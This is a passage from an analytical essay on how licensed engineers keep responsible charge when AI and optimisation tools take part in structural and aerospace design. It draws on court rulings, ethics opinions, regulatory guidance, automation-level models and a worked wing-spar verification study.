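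After a 27-day hearing, a state commission found both engineers grossly negligent, and the licensing board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate. The court upheld this. Gillum argued that custom allowed him to rely on the fabricator to design connections. The court replied that Missouri law made the engineer who sealed the plans responsible for the whole engineering project, including connections that someone else designed. An engineer could have someone else design or check a connection, but would still be responsible if nobody did it properly.

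The engineers also argued that their poor design of the rods could not justify discipline, because the rods had not failed. The court held that discipline, unlike a negligence claim, does not depend on what caused the collapse, so a board can discipline an engineer for a careless design even if the structure is still standing. It held that the care an engineer owes is "directly proportional to the potential for harm", so an omission that might be an oversight in a harmless part can be gross negligence in a walkway. It also treated the firm's failure to follow its own checking procedure as evidence of negligence. A firm that adopts a strict policy on AI and then ignores it could face the same problem.

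The profession judged Gillum less harshly than the court did. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2007) recounts that its conduct committee recommended expelling him. The society's board found him "vicariously responsible" but not grossly negligent, and suspended his membership for three years. The court's view seems better founded because, as well as being responsible for Duncan's mistakes, Gillum himself failed to make sure that anyone had reviewed the drawings before he sealed them.

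*Duncan* is binding only in Missouri and rests on that state's statute. Missouri's rules also set out how an engineer may delegate design work. A specialty engineer designs part of a structure and seals those drawings, and the engineer in overall charge reviews them and confirms in writing that they meet the project's requirements. An optimisation machine cannot take the specialty engineer's place, because it has no licence and cannot seal anything.

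### Sealing a design that someone else made

Twenty years later, the Supreme Court of Missouri considered an engineer who had carefully checked an architect's plans but had not supervised their preparation (*Bird v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers, Professional Land Surveyors*, 2008). The architect had designed a warehouse but refused to seal the plans because of an unpaid $17,000 invoice. The builder hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, to finish the job. Bird reviewed everything, did the structural calculations, revised the roof and put his seal on every page. The licensing board suspended him for three years because he had not supervised the architect's earlier work.

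The court reversed the suspension. Nobody claimed the plans were substandard, and Bird had accepted responsibility for all of them. The court held that the duty of immediate personal supervision applies to work by unlicensed people, such as drafters, and does not require one licensed professional to supervise another.

On this reasoning, an engineer should treat an optimisation machine like an unlicensed drafter and direct its work before sealing it. But the court also accepted that engineers may use details from standard texts or earlier drawings. An engineer would have a weak case for treating a generated roof truss of unusual shape as another borrowed detail, because engineers trust a standard detail partly for its record in other buildings, and a newly generated truss has no such record.

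### The NSPE opinion on AI

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, a voluntary American body, publishes advisory opinions on imagined cases. One opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), concerns an experienced environmental engineer, Engineer A. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's work has retired. A client wants a report on a chemical contaminant, plus plans and specifications for changes to groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A drafts both with AI software that is new to the market and unfamiliar to Engineer A.

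Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gives the plans only a cursory review and makes a few adjustments to suit the site. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require.

The first of the board's three questions was whether using AI for the report was ethical, given that Engineer A had checked it thoroughly. The board found it partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had verified the text, but had put the client's private information into an open AI system without permission and had not cited the technical sources.

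The board then asked whether it was ethical to use AI for the plans when Engineer A had reviewed them only "at a high level". It answered that using the tool was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had misused it by failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing the documents.

Finally, the board found that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, but advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. This is hard to reconcile with the board's own discussion, where it concluded that the AI had shaped the documents so fundamentally that its use warranted disclosure. NSPE kept both passages when it reprinted the case for its members in 2025.

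According to the opinion, the high-level review was not enough because the missed errors showed a lack of diligence and AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. NSPE's definition of responsible charge also requires an engineer to take an active part in the design from conception to completion, so reviewing only the finished documents does not count.

If the plans had been correct, the argument from missed errors would not apply, but Engineer A would still have failed to meet the definition. However, the definition does not explain why the board treated the report and the plans differently. In both cases Engineer A supplied the information, let the software produce a draft and then revised it. The main difference was how carefully Engineer A checked the draft. In practice, the board seems to have accepted a late review when it was thorough.

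The board also recalled an earlier case, 98-3, in which an engineer bought a CD-ROM whose makers promised that people who had never designed a highway could do so with a few clicks. He then offered design services in fields where he had no experience, which the board found unethical. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation for the North Carolina board, applies the same principle to AI, which engineers may not use to extend their competence. Being able to generate a plausible aircraft bracket does not make a bridge engineer competent to approve it.

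### Where responsible charge is lost

Small changes to the sports hall example show where an engineer would lose responsible charge. The answers below are inferences from the wording of North Carolina's rule, not decisions by its board.

| What the engineer does | Is she in responsible charge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the loads, changes the limits after an early result and checks the final forces by another method | Yes | She controls the work throughout |
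| Lets a subcontractor run the software, but approves the loads first and orders a second run | Yes | The subcontractor need not be her employee |
| Never learns that an AI agent filled in a missing snow load | No | She does not know an important parameter |
| Checks everything, but only her manager can reject the roof | No | She lacks the authority to refuse |
| Controls everything but keeps no records | Perhaps, but she may be unable to prove it | The burden of proof is on her |
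| First sees the finished roof, then spends two weeks checking it | Doubtful | She had no control while it was developing |

There are good reasons to involve the reviewer early. A reviewer who receives a finished model tends to check what is in it and can easily overlook a missing load. She may also feel pressure to accept the design once others have ordered steel for it. The last case may still seem unfair, because two weeks of checking could protect the children in the hall better than loose supervision from the start. *Bird* might even support the reviewer if a licensed engineer had designed the roof.

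Software makes this problem easier to fix. She can treat the finished roof as a draft, write her own list of loads without looking at the original, and run the search again under her own direction. She may lose a day if the machine returns the same roof, but a different roof would give her something to investigate.

### American guidance on AI

In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), North Carolina's licensing board requires engineers who use AI to stay in responsible charge of every part of the work. According to Evans, engineers must also control the input data, validate the output and keep records of both. The work must be reproducible without AI.

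That last requirement is hard to apply to a generated shape. It makes more sense to read "reproducible" as meaning that the engineer must be able to show by conventional analysis that the finished design is strong enough. If it meant arriving at the same shape without the software, engineers could hardly use such tools at all, because nobody could repeat a search over a million elements by hand.

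National bodies have less direct power. NCEES (2025) reported that its council had adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to Idaho's engineers for their "awareness and consideration". The board noted in its letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), that the statement was not part of Idaho law or rule.

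Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reproduces the position of NCARB, the national council for architects, which followed a workshop with 150 licensing board members in June 2024. NCARB acknowledges legitimate questions about how AI might change an architect's responsibility. ICOR, a group of councils that includes NCARB and NCEES, has issued principles for several design professions. Legal 500 finds that these bodies agree that AI does not displace professional responsibility and that a qualified person must review its output. But they have not established one binding method of review, so each firm decides how much checking is enough.

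The ACEC Research Institute is the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, which represents firms. For *Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026), it interviewed 21 people: leaders of engineering firms, public clients, software suppliers, AI consultants, licensing officials, and insurance and legal specialists. They agreed that responsibility stays with the firm and its licensed engineers. Participants concerned with licensing added that responsible charge requires engineers to stay involved and be able to evaluate AI-assisted analyses independently, not just review the final product.

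The researchers chose these people for their experience, so their agreement doesn't measure opinion across the profession. It may also mean less than it appears to, because clients, insurers and software suppliers all benefit when responsibility stays with the engineer. They can agree to that without spending anything, whereas giving the engineer two extra days to check a roof would cost someone money. The institute advises firms not to let schedules compromise engineering judgement, but leaves them to apply that advice themselves.

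An NSPE position statement proposes extending responsibility further, by holding people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems to the standards of engineering licensure if those systems directly affect public safety. That could include the programmers of an optimisation machine. The proposal would help where a flaw lies in the evaluator, which a signatory may have no practical way to examine. However, it is the society's policy, not law. Regulators would also have to decide which developers it covered, because the same software may size both a bookshelf and a hospital roof.

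### Canada, Britain and Australia

Canada's provinces and territories license engineers much as American states do. British Columbia also requires a documented independent review of structural designs by a second engineer. The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada (RAIC) holds that AI does not replace an architect's duty of care, and that the architect remains responsible for validating its output.

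Britain relies less on licences. Anyone may call themselves an engineer, and most engineering work is open to people without the title of Chartered Engineer. The law reserves a few tasks, such as designing large reservoirs, for engineers on official panels. Since October 2023, a client in England who uses more than one contractor on building work must appoint a principal designer to plan and monitor the design so that it complies with building regulations. The principal designer may be a company, so the duty need not fall on one engineer who personally seals the design.

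In Queensland, Australia, only a registered professional engineer, or someone they directly supervise, may provide professional engineering services. The law exempts work that only follows a prescriptive standard and needs no advanced calculations, so someone who picks a beam from a published table might not need to be registered. A person who optimises a sports hall roof could hardly rely on this exemption, even if the software made the task as easy as using the table.

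### Disclosure and records

Whether an engineer must tell a client about using AI increasingly depends on the contract. About two participants in the ACEC Research Institute study had seen infrastructure owners add clauses on acceptable uses, confidentiality, approval or disclosure. Most public clients cared more about the quality of the work than about whether engineers had used AI to produce it.

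Disclosure is most useful when it is specific. If the engineer says that an agent wrote the list of loads, the client can ask who reviewed that list, whereas a note that "AI assisted in this design" gives the client nothing to check. A conventional optimisation program might never trigger an AI disclosure clause, although its output can need just as much checking.

The institute's participants mostly wanted engineers to record their judgements instead of every exchange with an AI. Legal 500 recommends noting what the machine contributed, who tested it, how, against which source, and what they found. For the sports hall, an entry might show that the software assumed a snow load of 1.0 kN/m², and that the engineer compared this with the local code and raised it to 1.4 kN/m² because snow drifts against a taller building next door.

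Such an entry also helps the engineer check the design, because she has to look up the snow load to fill it in. In the guide's similar example about fire resistance, a language model invents a code provision by merging two real ones, and the architect seals the drawings because nobody had the job of tracing the citation. A written procedure would have assigned that job. But the guide also notes that a missing record does not prove that nobody checked, and that following a written method does not by itself satisfy the law.

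### New Jersey's bill

New Jersey has considered a single model policy for all its licensed professions. The bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *A4731* (2026), defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data, simulates human communication and produces unscripted output "with limited or no human oversight". This definition would probably cover a language model that sets up a structural analysis, but probably not an ordinary topology optimisation program, which is not trained on data and does not simulate communication.

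The reference to oversight is also a problem because, as Mondaq notes, it could describe either how the system generates its output or how the professional uses it. If it describes the professional's use, an engineer who supervises the software closely might fall outside the policy.

If the bill became law, state officials would have six months to write the model policy. Each licensing board would then adopt it, with changes to suit its profession, within nine months or by its next regular meeting. The bill itself sets no penalty and does not define a violation. It was introduced on 10 March 2026 and cleared two Assembly committees. By October it was before the Appropriations Committee, and neither chamber had passed it.

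### When the seal is a formality

Critics can fairly object that a seal proves only that someone applied it. The North Carolina board had about 34,000 licensed engineers in December 2025. According to figures Evans presents, about 48 of its cases in the 2025 financial year concerned individual engineers, or roughly one for every 700. Members of the public brought nearly half of the engineering cases. But if a load is missing from a design, the public has nothing to complain about until the roof sags or falls, so an engineer who seals unchecked designs could go unnoticed for years. The low number may also mean that most engineers follow the rules, and the figures cannot show which explanation is right.

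Some seals are fake. Evans describes a national rise in freelancers who sell drawings online under real engineers' licence numbers, and notes that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents. He suggests that engineers may eventually have to use authenticated electronic seals. These can show who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the engineer checked the loads.

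In *Bird*, the Supreme Court of Missouri reasoned that personal responsibility gives the person who seals a design an extra incentive to get it right. The incentive can work even if boards rarely inspect designs, because an engineer may fear being sued later or losing her licence. But it cannot give her time, information or authority that her employer withholds.

Signing might be less of a formality if engineers had to sign more specific statements. Since June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida's courts has had to confirm that the legal authorities it cites exist, according to Mondaq. A licensing board could similarly require an engineer to state that she has personally reviewed the list of loads and to name the person who repeated the analysis. It would be harder for her to sign such a statement without doing the work, and if she did, investigators could more easily prove it false.

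### Engineers who need no licence

Most American states have an industrial exemption, which lets engineers design their employer's products without a licence. Many engineers who design cars, machinery and surgical tools therefore never seal a drawing. The exemption has some justification. A manufacturer can test prototypes before selling anything, whereas a one-off building rarely has a full-size prototype. The manufacturer is also normally liable for defects, and may need a regulator's approval for products such as medical devices.

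The argument is weaker when an exempt company does work that resembles a one-off project. In September 2018, a gas utility in Massachusetts replaced an old main using plans drawn up by its own staff. The plans did not allow for the lines that sensed pressure in the old main. When workers shut that main down, the control equipment registered falling pressure and let too much gas into the rest of the system. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person and damaged more than 100 buildings. Federal investigators recommended that Massachusetts end the exemption for such work, and it did. If the plans had needed a seal, a named engineer would have had a duty to check for such an omission, though they might still have missed it.

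Aviation uses a different system. In the United States, a new type of aircraft cannot enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that it meets the agency's safety rules. The FAA cannot examine every calculation, so it authorises other people to act for it. A designated engineering representative may approve technical data within a defined field, such as structures. The agency can also authorise a company to run a unit whose members approve designs on the FAA's behalf.

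The European Union Aviation Safety Agency approves a company as a design organisation only if it shows that it has suitable staff and procedures, including an independent check of the evidence that a design complies with the rules. A compliance verification engineer who did not write the documents signs them, and the head of the design organisation signs a declaration for the whole product. For an optimised bracket, specialists in strength, fatigue and materials might each examine the evidence in their own field.

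This system addresses a weakness of the personal seal, because the regulator can examine the company's procedures as well as one engineer's conduct. But the people who approve a design often work for the company that wants to sell it. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known of safety concerns and not told the agency. In 2020, Congress made it unlawful for supervisors at large aircraft manufacturers to interfere with the work of employees who act for the FAA, so that those employees could refuse approval without pressure.

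## How to divide the work between people and machines

An engineer who is free to refuse a design still needs a job that a person can do well. Someone has to decide which parts of the work go to software, which go to people, and who checks the results. Human-factors researchers call this function allocation.

To design a wing spar, the main lengthwise beam inside an aircraft wing, a team must choose the loads, draw the shape, calculate the stresses, decide whether to trust those calculations and approve the design. The team could divide these jobs between people and machines by asking which does each one better, how much freedom the machine should have, or what evidence would justify accepting each result.

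### By who is better at what

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared the abilities of people and machines. They judged machines better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks reliably, calculating, and doing many things at once. They judged people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and using judgement.

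For the spar, this means the computer solves the equations and an engineer chooses the loads, which is still a sensible first guess. But some entries are out of date. Computers now store and retrieve far more than any person can, and often recognise patterns better. A team that divides work by ability has to redo the division whenever the software improves.

The list also treats people and machines as interchangeable. Nehemiah Jordan objected in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963) that they are complementary and cannot usefully be compared. To compare them on a task, someone has to describe the task exactly, and an engineer can then usually build a machine that does it better, so people are left with the tasks that nobody managed to describe.

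Handing one task to a machine changes the tasks left to people. If software draws a spar, the engineer stops drawing and starts checking drawings. A comparison of human and machine abilities, such as Fitts's list, might show that the software draws better than she does, but it would not show how well she checks drawings after years of not making any.

### By how much the machine does

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Engineers mostly know the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000):

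| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
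| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

One number cannot describe a whole job, so Parasuraman and his colleagues applied the scale separately to four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. An optimisation machine for the spar might be at level 1 for gathering information, because the designer types in every load. It would be near the top for analysis, because it tests thousands of candidates without human input. If it then presents the best three, it is at level 3 for choosing.

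Separating the stages can reveal an unintended change. If the team replaces the program with an AI agent that fills in missing loads, the software takes over part of the information gathering, where a mistake does the most damage. The designer still picks from three spars and may feel just as much in control.

A level shows who acts, but not whether anyone has good reason to accept the result. Suppose two engineers each approve a spar before the software sends it to the workshop. Both approvals count as level 5, even if one engineer has recalculated the stresses with a separate program and the other has only looked at a coloured picture. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the American military, recommended giving up such levels, partly because they focus attention on the computer rather than on how people and computers work together.

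### EASA's levels for aviation

Regulators still find levels useful. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by its relationship to the person who uses it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

- At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision.
- At Level 1, it helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide.
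- At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it.
- At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

EASA's detailed guidance does not yet cover all of these in final form. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA presents it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. In October, Tan still listed Issue 03 as proposed. According to an unofficial commentary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft splits Level 3 into 3A, where a remote person can step in when the system raises an alert, and 3B, where no person takes part.

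These levels suit a system whose user can override it during a flight. They fit design software less well, because the designer has weeks to intervene and the consequences for passengers come years later. EASA's conference paper sets a different test for software tools, based on evidence about their output. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. This test gives different results for the two engineers at level 5.

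### The triangle of design responsibility

Most automation scales cover two parties, a person and a machine. *A team of three* (Pradas Gómez, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a third by separating language models from conventional software. Its "triangle of design responsibility" has the designer, conventional tools and the language model at its corners. A point in the triangle shows each one's share of the responsibility, and the shares add up to 100%. If a designer uses a model to discuss what to do next, the point lies halfway between the designer and the model. If a model passes data to the right analysis program with no person involved, the point lies halfway between the model and the tools, and the designer's share is zero.

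The researchers spent 15 minutes presenting the triangle to staff at GKN Aerospace and the truck maker MAN. Of the 54 people who answered a survey, 91% understood it and 83% thought it useful. The researchers also placed 40 research papers on the triangle and found that 38 used language models much like ordinary tools. One paper, at the model's corner, described a competition in which researchers built whatever ChatGPT decided.

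The triangle shows a real difference between conventional solvers, which give the same answer every time, and language models, which may not. It works better as a chart of who does the work than as a picture of responsibility, in which Pradas Gómez and colleagues include both control and accountability. A designer can hand half the control to a model, but she still owes the passengers a full explanation if the spar breaks. A point where her share is zero misleadingly suggests that nobody is accountable.

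### By what evidence can justify accepting each piece

Tan asks how to justify accepting each piece of work, whether a person or a machine produced it. An engineer first splits the job into units small enough to accept by a single method. Each unit has a record of the requirement, any approved formalisation, how a result is accepted, what happens if it isn't, and the evidence behind each assumption. AI may take part only once all that evidence is in place, which Tan calls "ready".

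Every unit belongs to one of five types:

| Type | How the result is produced or accepted | What this guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Deterministic gate | A program with fixed rules checks the AI's output | Everything accepted satisfies the formalisation, if the checker is sound | Whether the formalisation captures the requirement |
| B. Statistical gate | The AI's output must reach a score that engineers have calibrated on cases with known answers | At a stated confidence, a limit on the error rate among accepted outputs and a minimum share accepted | Whether any particular output is right |
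| C. Human judgement or adjudication | An authorised person does the work with AI advice, or accepts an AI draft | A named person with authority released the result, and the record shows what the AI contributed | Whether that person was right |
| D. Retained tool | An established conventional program produces the result | No AI output replaced the tool's, and the tool stayed within its tested range | Whether the model given to the tool suits the question |
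| E. No AI | Usually, people do the work | No AI output contributed | Whether the work is right |

The team divides the work by applying these rules in order. If a conventional tool already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, the team keeps the tool. If AI cannot help or the rules forbid it, people work without it. If AI may advise but its output may not become the final result, a person makes the judgement. In all other cases AI may produce the result, and the team checks it with a deterministic gate if it has one, a statistical gate if not, and a human adjudicator if it has neither. A checker counts only if it already exists.

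Deterministic gates are most useful where something is hard to make but easy to measure, such as a computer drawing of a complicated part. The team does not have to trust the AI, because the gate's guarantee does not depend on how good the AI is. A strict gate may reject many sound drawings, which wastes time but does not reduce safety.

A statistical gate works only for recurring tasks, such as summarising thousands of similar inspections, so engineers cannot use it for a single spar. It must accept some minimum share of the outputs, because a gate that rejected everything would never make an error. Engineers have to recalibrate it when the AI or the kind of work changes.

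Human approval guarantees that a procedure was followed, though firms often treat it as another test. As Tan puts it, "Human authority does not imply human correctness". If an approved spar breaks, the record shows who released it, on what evidence and why. That helps the people harmed to get an answer, but it does not make the approval more likely to have been right. AI advice may improve the approver's judgement or, through automation bias, make it worse.

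Keeping an old tool has a similar limit. The program that analysed the Sleipner platform was well established, but the engineers gave it a model made of badly shaped blocks.

For recurring work, Tan also derives when a gate improves on the process it replaces. With a sound deterministic gate, the share of results that meet the real requirement changes by

P(E) × (q − γ)

Here P(E) is the share of AI outputs that the gate accepts, q is the error rate engineers would have had on the accepted cases without AI, and γ is the share of accepted outputs that satisfy the formalisation but not the requirement. Suppose the gate accepts 80% of outputs, engineers would have got 3% of those cases wrong, and γ is 1%. The share of good results then rises by 1.6 percentage points. But if the gate accepts mainly easy cases, where engineers would have got only 0.5% wrong, the share falls by 0.4 percentage points,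 even though the checker made no mistakes.

The formula assumes that engineers handle the rejected cases as well as they would have without AI. γ, the loss from an incomplete formalisation, is often impossible to measure.

The greatest weakness of Tan's approach is that a design may be unsound even when each of its units is sound. At the Hyatt Regency, the engineer and the fabricator each believed that the other had designed the connections. Tan requires evidence that the units together cover the whole requirement, but that evidence generally rests on human judgement. If a reviewer looks only at the list of what the gates leave out, nobody checks an item that is missing from both that list and the list of what the gates cover. Two engineers may also split the same job differently and reach different answers about where AI belongs. Tan accepts these limits and does not claim that complete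 records for every unit make a design safe.

### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the framework on an aluminium spar segment 2.4 metres long, clamped at one end and loaded at the other. Of the 17 units of work, AI did one, writing the program that draws the spar, subject to a deterministic gate. Conventional tools did six. In four units Tan accepted or rejected material that AI had drafted or supplied, and in the other six Tan made the judgement with AI advice available. Before the run, Tan fixed the rules, the tools and the material data, and stored digital fingerprints of 61 files so that any later change would show.

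The language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the drawing program in about 40 seconds, without access to the checker or to an existing correct version. The gate made 23 checks on the shape, with a tolerance of a millionth of a metre on positions and radii, and the shape passed them all on the first attempt. Tan had tested the gate on drawings with deliberate errors, including one with a hole only 1 mm out of place, and it had rejected every one.

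Conventional software then calculated the stresses three times, with the spar divided into 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 elements. To pass, a stress had to be below the yield stress. It also had to change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes, because the stress in a real spar does not depend on the mesh.

The flanges, the wide strips along the top and bottom, had a yield stress of 469 MPa. Their highest stress under the rule was 246.5 MPa on the fine mesh, only 53% of yield. On the medium mesh it had been 182.6 MPa, so the change was

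(246.5 − 182.6) / 246.5 = 25.9%

The flange therefore did not pass. The stiffeners, the plates that brace the spar, also failed the mesh test, with a change of 16.4%. The design did pass the buckling check. The calculated buckling load was 4.8 times the applied load, well above the required 1.5, and hardly changed between meshes.

A peak stress of half the yield stress was not enough to accept the design, because the peak was 35% higher on the fine mesh than on the medium one. If it rose by 35% with each further refinement, it would exceed the yield stress after three more. The rise might also be an artefact, because the calculated stress at an idealised sharp corner can keep rising as the mesh is refined, although no real corner is perfectly sharp. The two possibilities can't be distinguished from the numbers alone. Tan referred the stress results to engineering judgement, without concluding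 that the spar was safe or that it would break.

### What the rule missed

Tan had expected a misleading stress peak at the clamp and excluded the nearest 20 cm from the flange measure. But the highest remaining stress was at the other end, at a corner where the computer model applied the load through a rigid connection. Tan had approved the rule as a fair version of the requirement, but it made no allowance for that corner.

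After recording the verdicts, Tan checked the flange stress again, leaving out 20 cm at each end. It barely changed between meshes, from 179.4 to 179.7 MPa. A second exclusion zone would have let the flange pass at 38% of yield, and it may be the right rule for this spar. But if Tan had added it after seeing which corner caused the problem, the pass would have shown only that someone could find a rule to fit the result. An engineer with a deadline has a strong incentive to find one. Because the rule was already fixed, the missing zone stayed visible, and Tan left any correction to a new version and a new run. Even with the second zone, the stress check would not have passed, because the stress in the stiffeners still changed by 13% between meshes when Tan left out the areas next to the flanges.

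Tan later applied the framework to records of the same analysis from April 2026 and found that none of the 22 items had all the evidence it needed. As far as the surviving evidence showed, some checks recorded as formal or statistical were human judgements that nobody had written down. The April work may still have been correct.

Tan invented the framework, approved the rules and judged the outcome, so the study shows only that one person could apply the method once. One drawing that passes at the first attempt does not show how often the AI succeeds. Nobody did the same job without the framework for comparison or loaded a real spar. AI also proposed findings for most of Tan's judgements, which may have influenced those judgements.

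A larger limitation for optimised design is that the study doesn't show how well such a gate would withstand optimisation. The AI only wrote a program to draw a spar whose dimensions Tan had already approved, and it was allowed at most three attempts. A search that tried thousands of shapes against the same gate would have had far more chances to find a flaw in the gate.

### Goals for people and the rest for machines

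Some researchers expect a simpler division, in which people set the goals and machines do everything else. The idea is common in electronic design automation (EDA), software for designing computer chips. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) suggests that AI agents may eventually run the early stages of chip design while engineers focus on objectives and high-level decisions. *Large Processor Chip Model* (2025) describes three levels of automation, the highest of which has the system start from a short description of functions and constraints and make trade-offs between competing goals itself.

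This division is attractive because people's values enter a design through its goals, and few engineers would miss the routine work. Chip design is also a favourable case for it. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026) finds that the automation closest to use is concentrated where "correctness signals are cheap and failure is contained", and a one-off roof meets neither condition.

For structures, the closest thing to a test is Gmeiner and colleagues' study of the ship's engine bracket. The five designers who worked without help, all new to the tool, divided the task this way and got the loads wrong, which is the part this division leaves to people.

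People also discover some of their requirements only when they see results. Nobody setting goals for the spar would have mentioned the corner at its tip. The question of how to treat it arose midway through the work, when someone responsible only for setting goals would no longer have been involved. If the machine also makes the trade-offs, as in the chip proposal, people have not even fully set the goals.

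*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) divides the human part more carefully, into clarifying a request, stating preferences, approving exceptions and signing off. It observes that human review is often just an unstated final step, and it asks who may overrule a tool's verdict or accept a remaining risk. Overruling a verdict or accepting a risk depends on the particular result, so people can't settle it in advance by setting goals. Setting only the goals is enough when they are complete and someone can test the product thoroughly before it can hurt anyone, but few one-off structures meet either condition.

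### Whether a director can judge the details

The chief engineer of an airliner is considered qualified without having drawn most of its parts, but she probably drew similar parts earlier in her career, and the people who draw them now can tell her when something worries them. A person who directs only machines may have neither advantage. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) applies an old warning to design: automation can erode the skills of the people who depend on it.

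People can easily judge some details they did not produce. A director can confirm that the upward forces on a spar equal the downward ones, whatever software drew it. A good rule can also replace experience. Someone who has never made a mesh would see a stress of 246.5 MPa against a limit of 469 MPa and approve the flange, but with Tan's rule they would see that the stress had not converged and would withhold approval.

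Deciding what to do next is harder, because someone has to judge whether the peak at the tip is an artefact, whether to refine the mesh there, and whether the real joint would spread the load differently. That takes a person who has seen misleading mesh results before. Of Tan's 17 units, 12 passed, two needed no verdict and three ended in a call for engineering judgement about the mesh, the adequacy of the analysis and the response to the unresolved stresses. The gates and tools handled the routine work and left the human judge mostly with work that needed detailed knowledge, and better automation would make the remaining cases harder still.

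Keeping the final decision does not solve this, because a person can hold the decision without being able to defend it. In interviews for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers were most comfortable with language models that left the decision to them. One software engineer explained, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision." That is the right standard, and a director can check whether she meets it by picking one stress from the report and tracing it back through the mesh and the formula to the load that caused it. If she cannot trace it, or cannot tell whether the explanation she gets is good, she is approving details she cannot judge.

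## Whether a machine can check a machine's design

An engineer who cannot trace a stress back to its load may want a second machine to do it for her. This helps only if the second machine would catch what the first one got wrong. An independent check is a check whose errors are unlikely to coincide with those of the process that made the design. A short formula shows why that matters:

P(releasing a flawed design) = P(flaw) × P(miss | flaw)

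The last term is the chance that the check misses a flaw of the kind this process produces. Suppose one design in 100 has a serious flaw, and a checker missed 10% of the flaws in a trial. The firm would expect to release one flawed design in 1,000. But if the trial used people's mistakes, and the checker misses 80% of the mistakes this machine makes, the firm would release one flawed design in 125.

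### Person, organisation, method and data

A second engineer in the same office gives independence of person. She has not worked on the design, so she has less reason to defend it, but she reports to the same manager. A reviewer from another organisation does not report to that manager. Independence of method means reaching the answer another way, for example by hand calculation instead of simulation. Independence of data means taking the loads, material strengths and formulas from a source other than the designer's file.

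A project can have the first two kinds and lack the others. The Sleipner A platform had an outside verifier, but its reviewers did not recalculate the force on the wall by another method. The reviewers also needed independent data on the wall's strength, because the building code overstated it.

Two analysis programs from rival companies can seem more independent than they are. They share no code, but if both read the same file, they use the same mesh and the same list of loads. Agreement between them is good evidence against a bug in either program, but it gives no reason to think the list of loads is complete.

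### What machines check well

A program with fixed rules applies them in the same way to the four-hundredth design as to the first, whatever the time of day and whoever submitted the design. When a firm learns that the program missed a flaw, it can add a rule and recheck every earlier design overnight. A human reviewer can't recheck them that quickly and may forget the lesson.

Some programs can check more than any person could. *UPPAAi* (2026) describes a system where a language model helps a user build a model of a timed system, such as a controller that must respond within a set period. A separate program, UPPAAL, then checks the model exhaustively against a stated property. The language model proposes and UPPAAL verifies because, according to the paper, a loop of generating and checking is only as reliable as its checker, and language models do not reliably check their own work.

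Machines may also help identify what a check should cover. Brian Neff, an engineer at the instrument maker Liquid Instruments, told EEWorld that AI can suggest operating conditions and failure scenarios that an engineer has overlooked. His company sells such a tool, but engineers can examine its suggestions with little effort.

However, a repeatable check misses the same things every time. If its rules leave out sideways buckling, it will miss sideways buckling in all 400 designs, whereas several human reviewers would probably not all overlook the same thing every time. Tan makes the related point that repeatability is not validation.

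A checker can also measure the wrong thing consistently. *Generation and Verification* (2026) used automated checkers, which look for violations of coding patterns, to compare AI-written code with human-written code from production cars. In the programming language C, the human code had 2.45 and 2.20 violations per function on the two checkers, more than any AI model's code. The best model's code had 1.22 and 0.54. These figures don't show that the human code was more dangerous, because the checkers counted a violation whenever a function lacked its own safeguard, even if another part of the program made that safeguard unnecessary.

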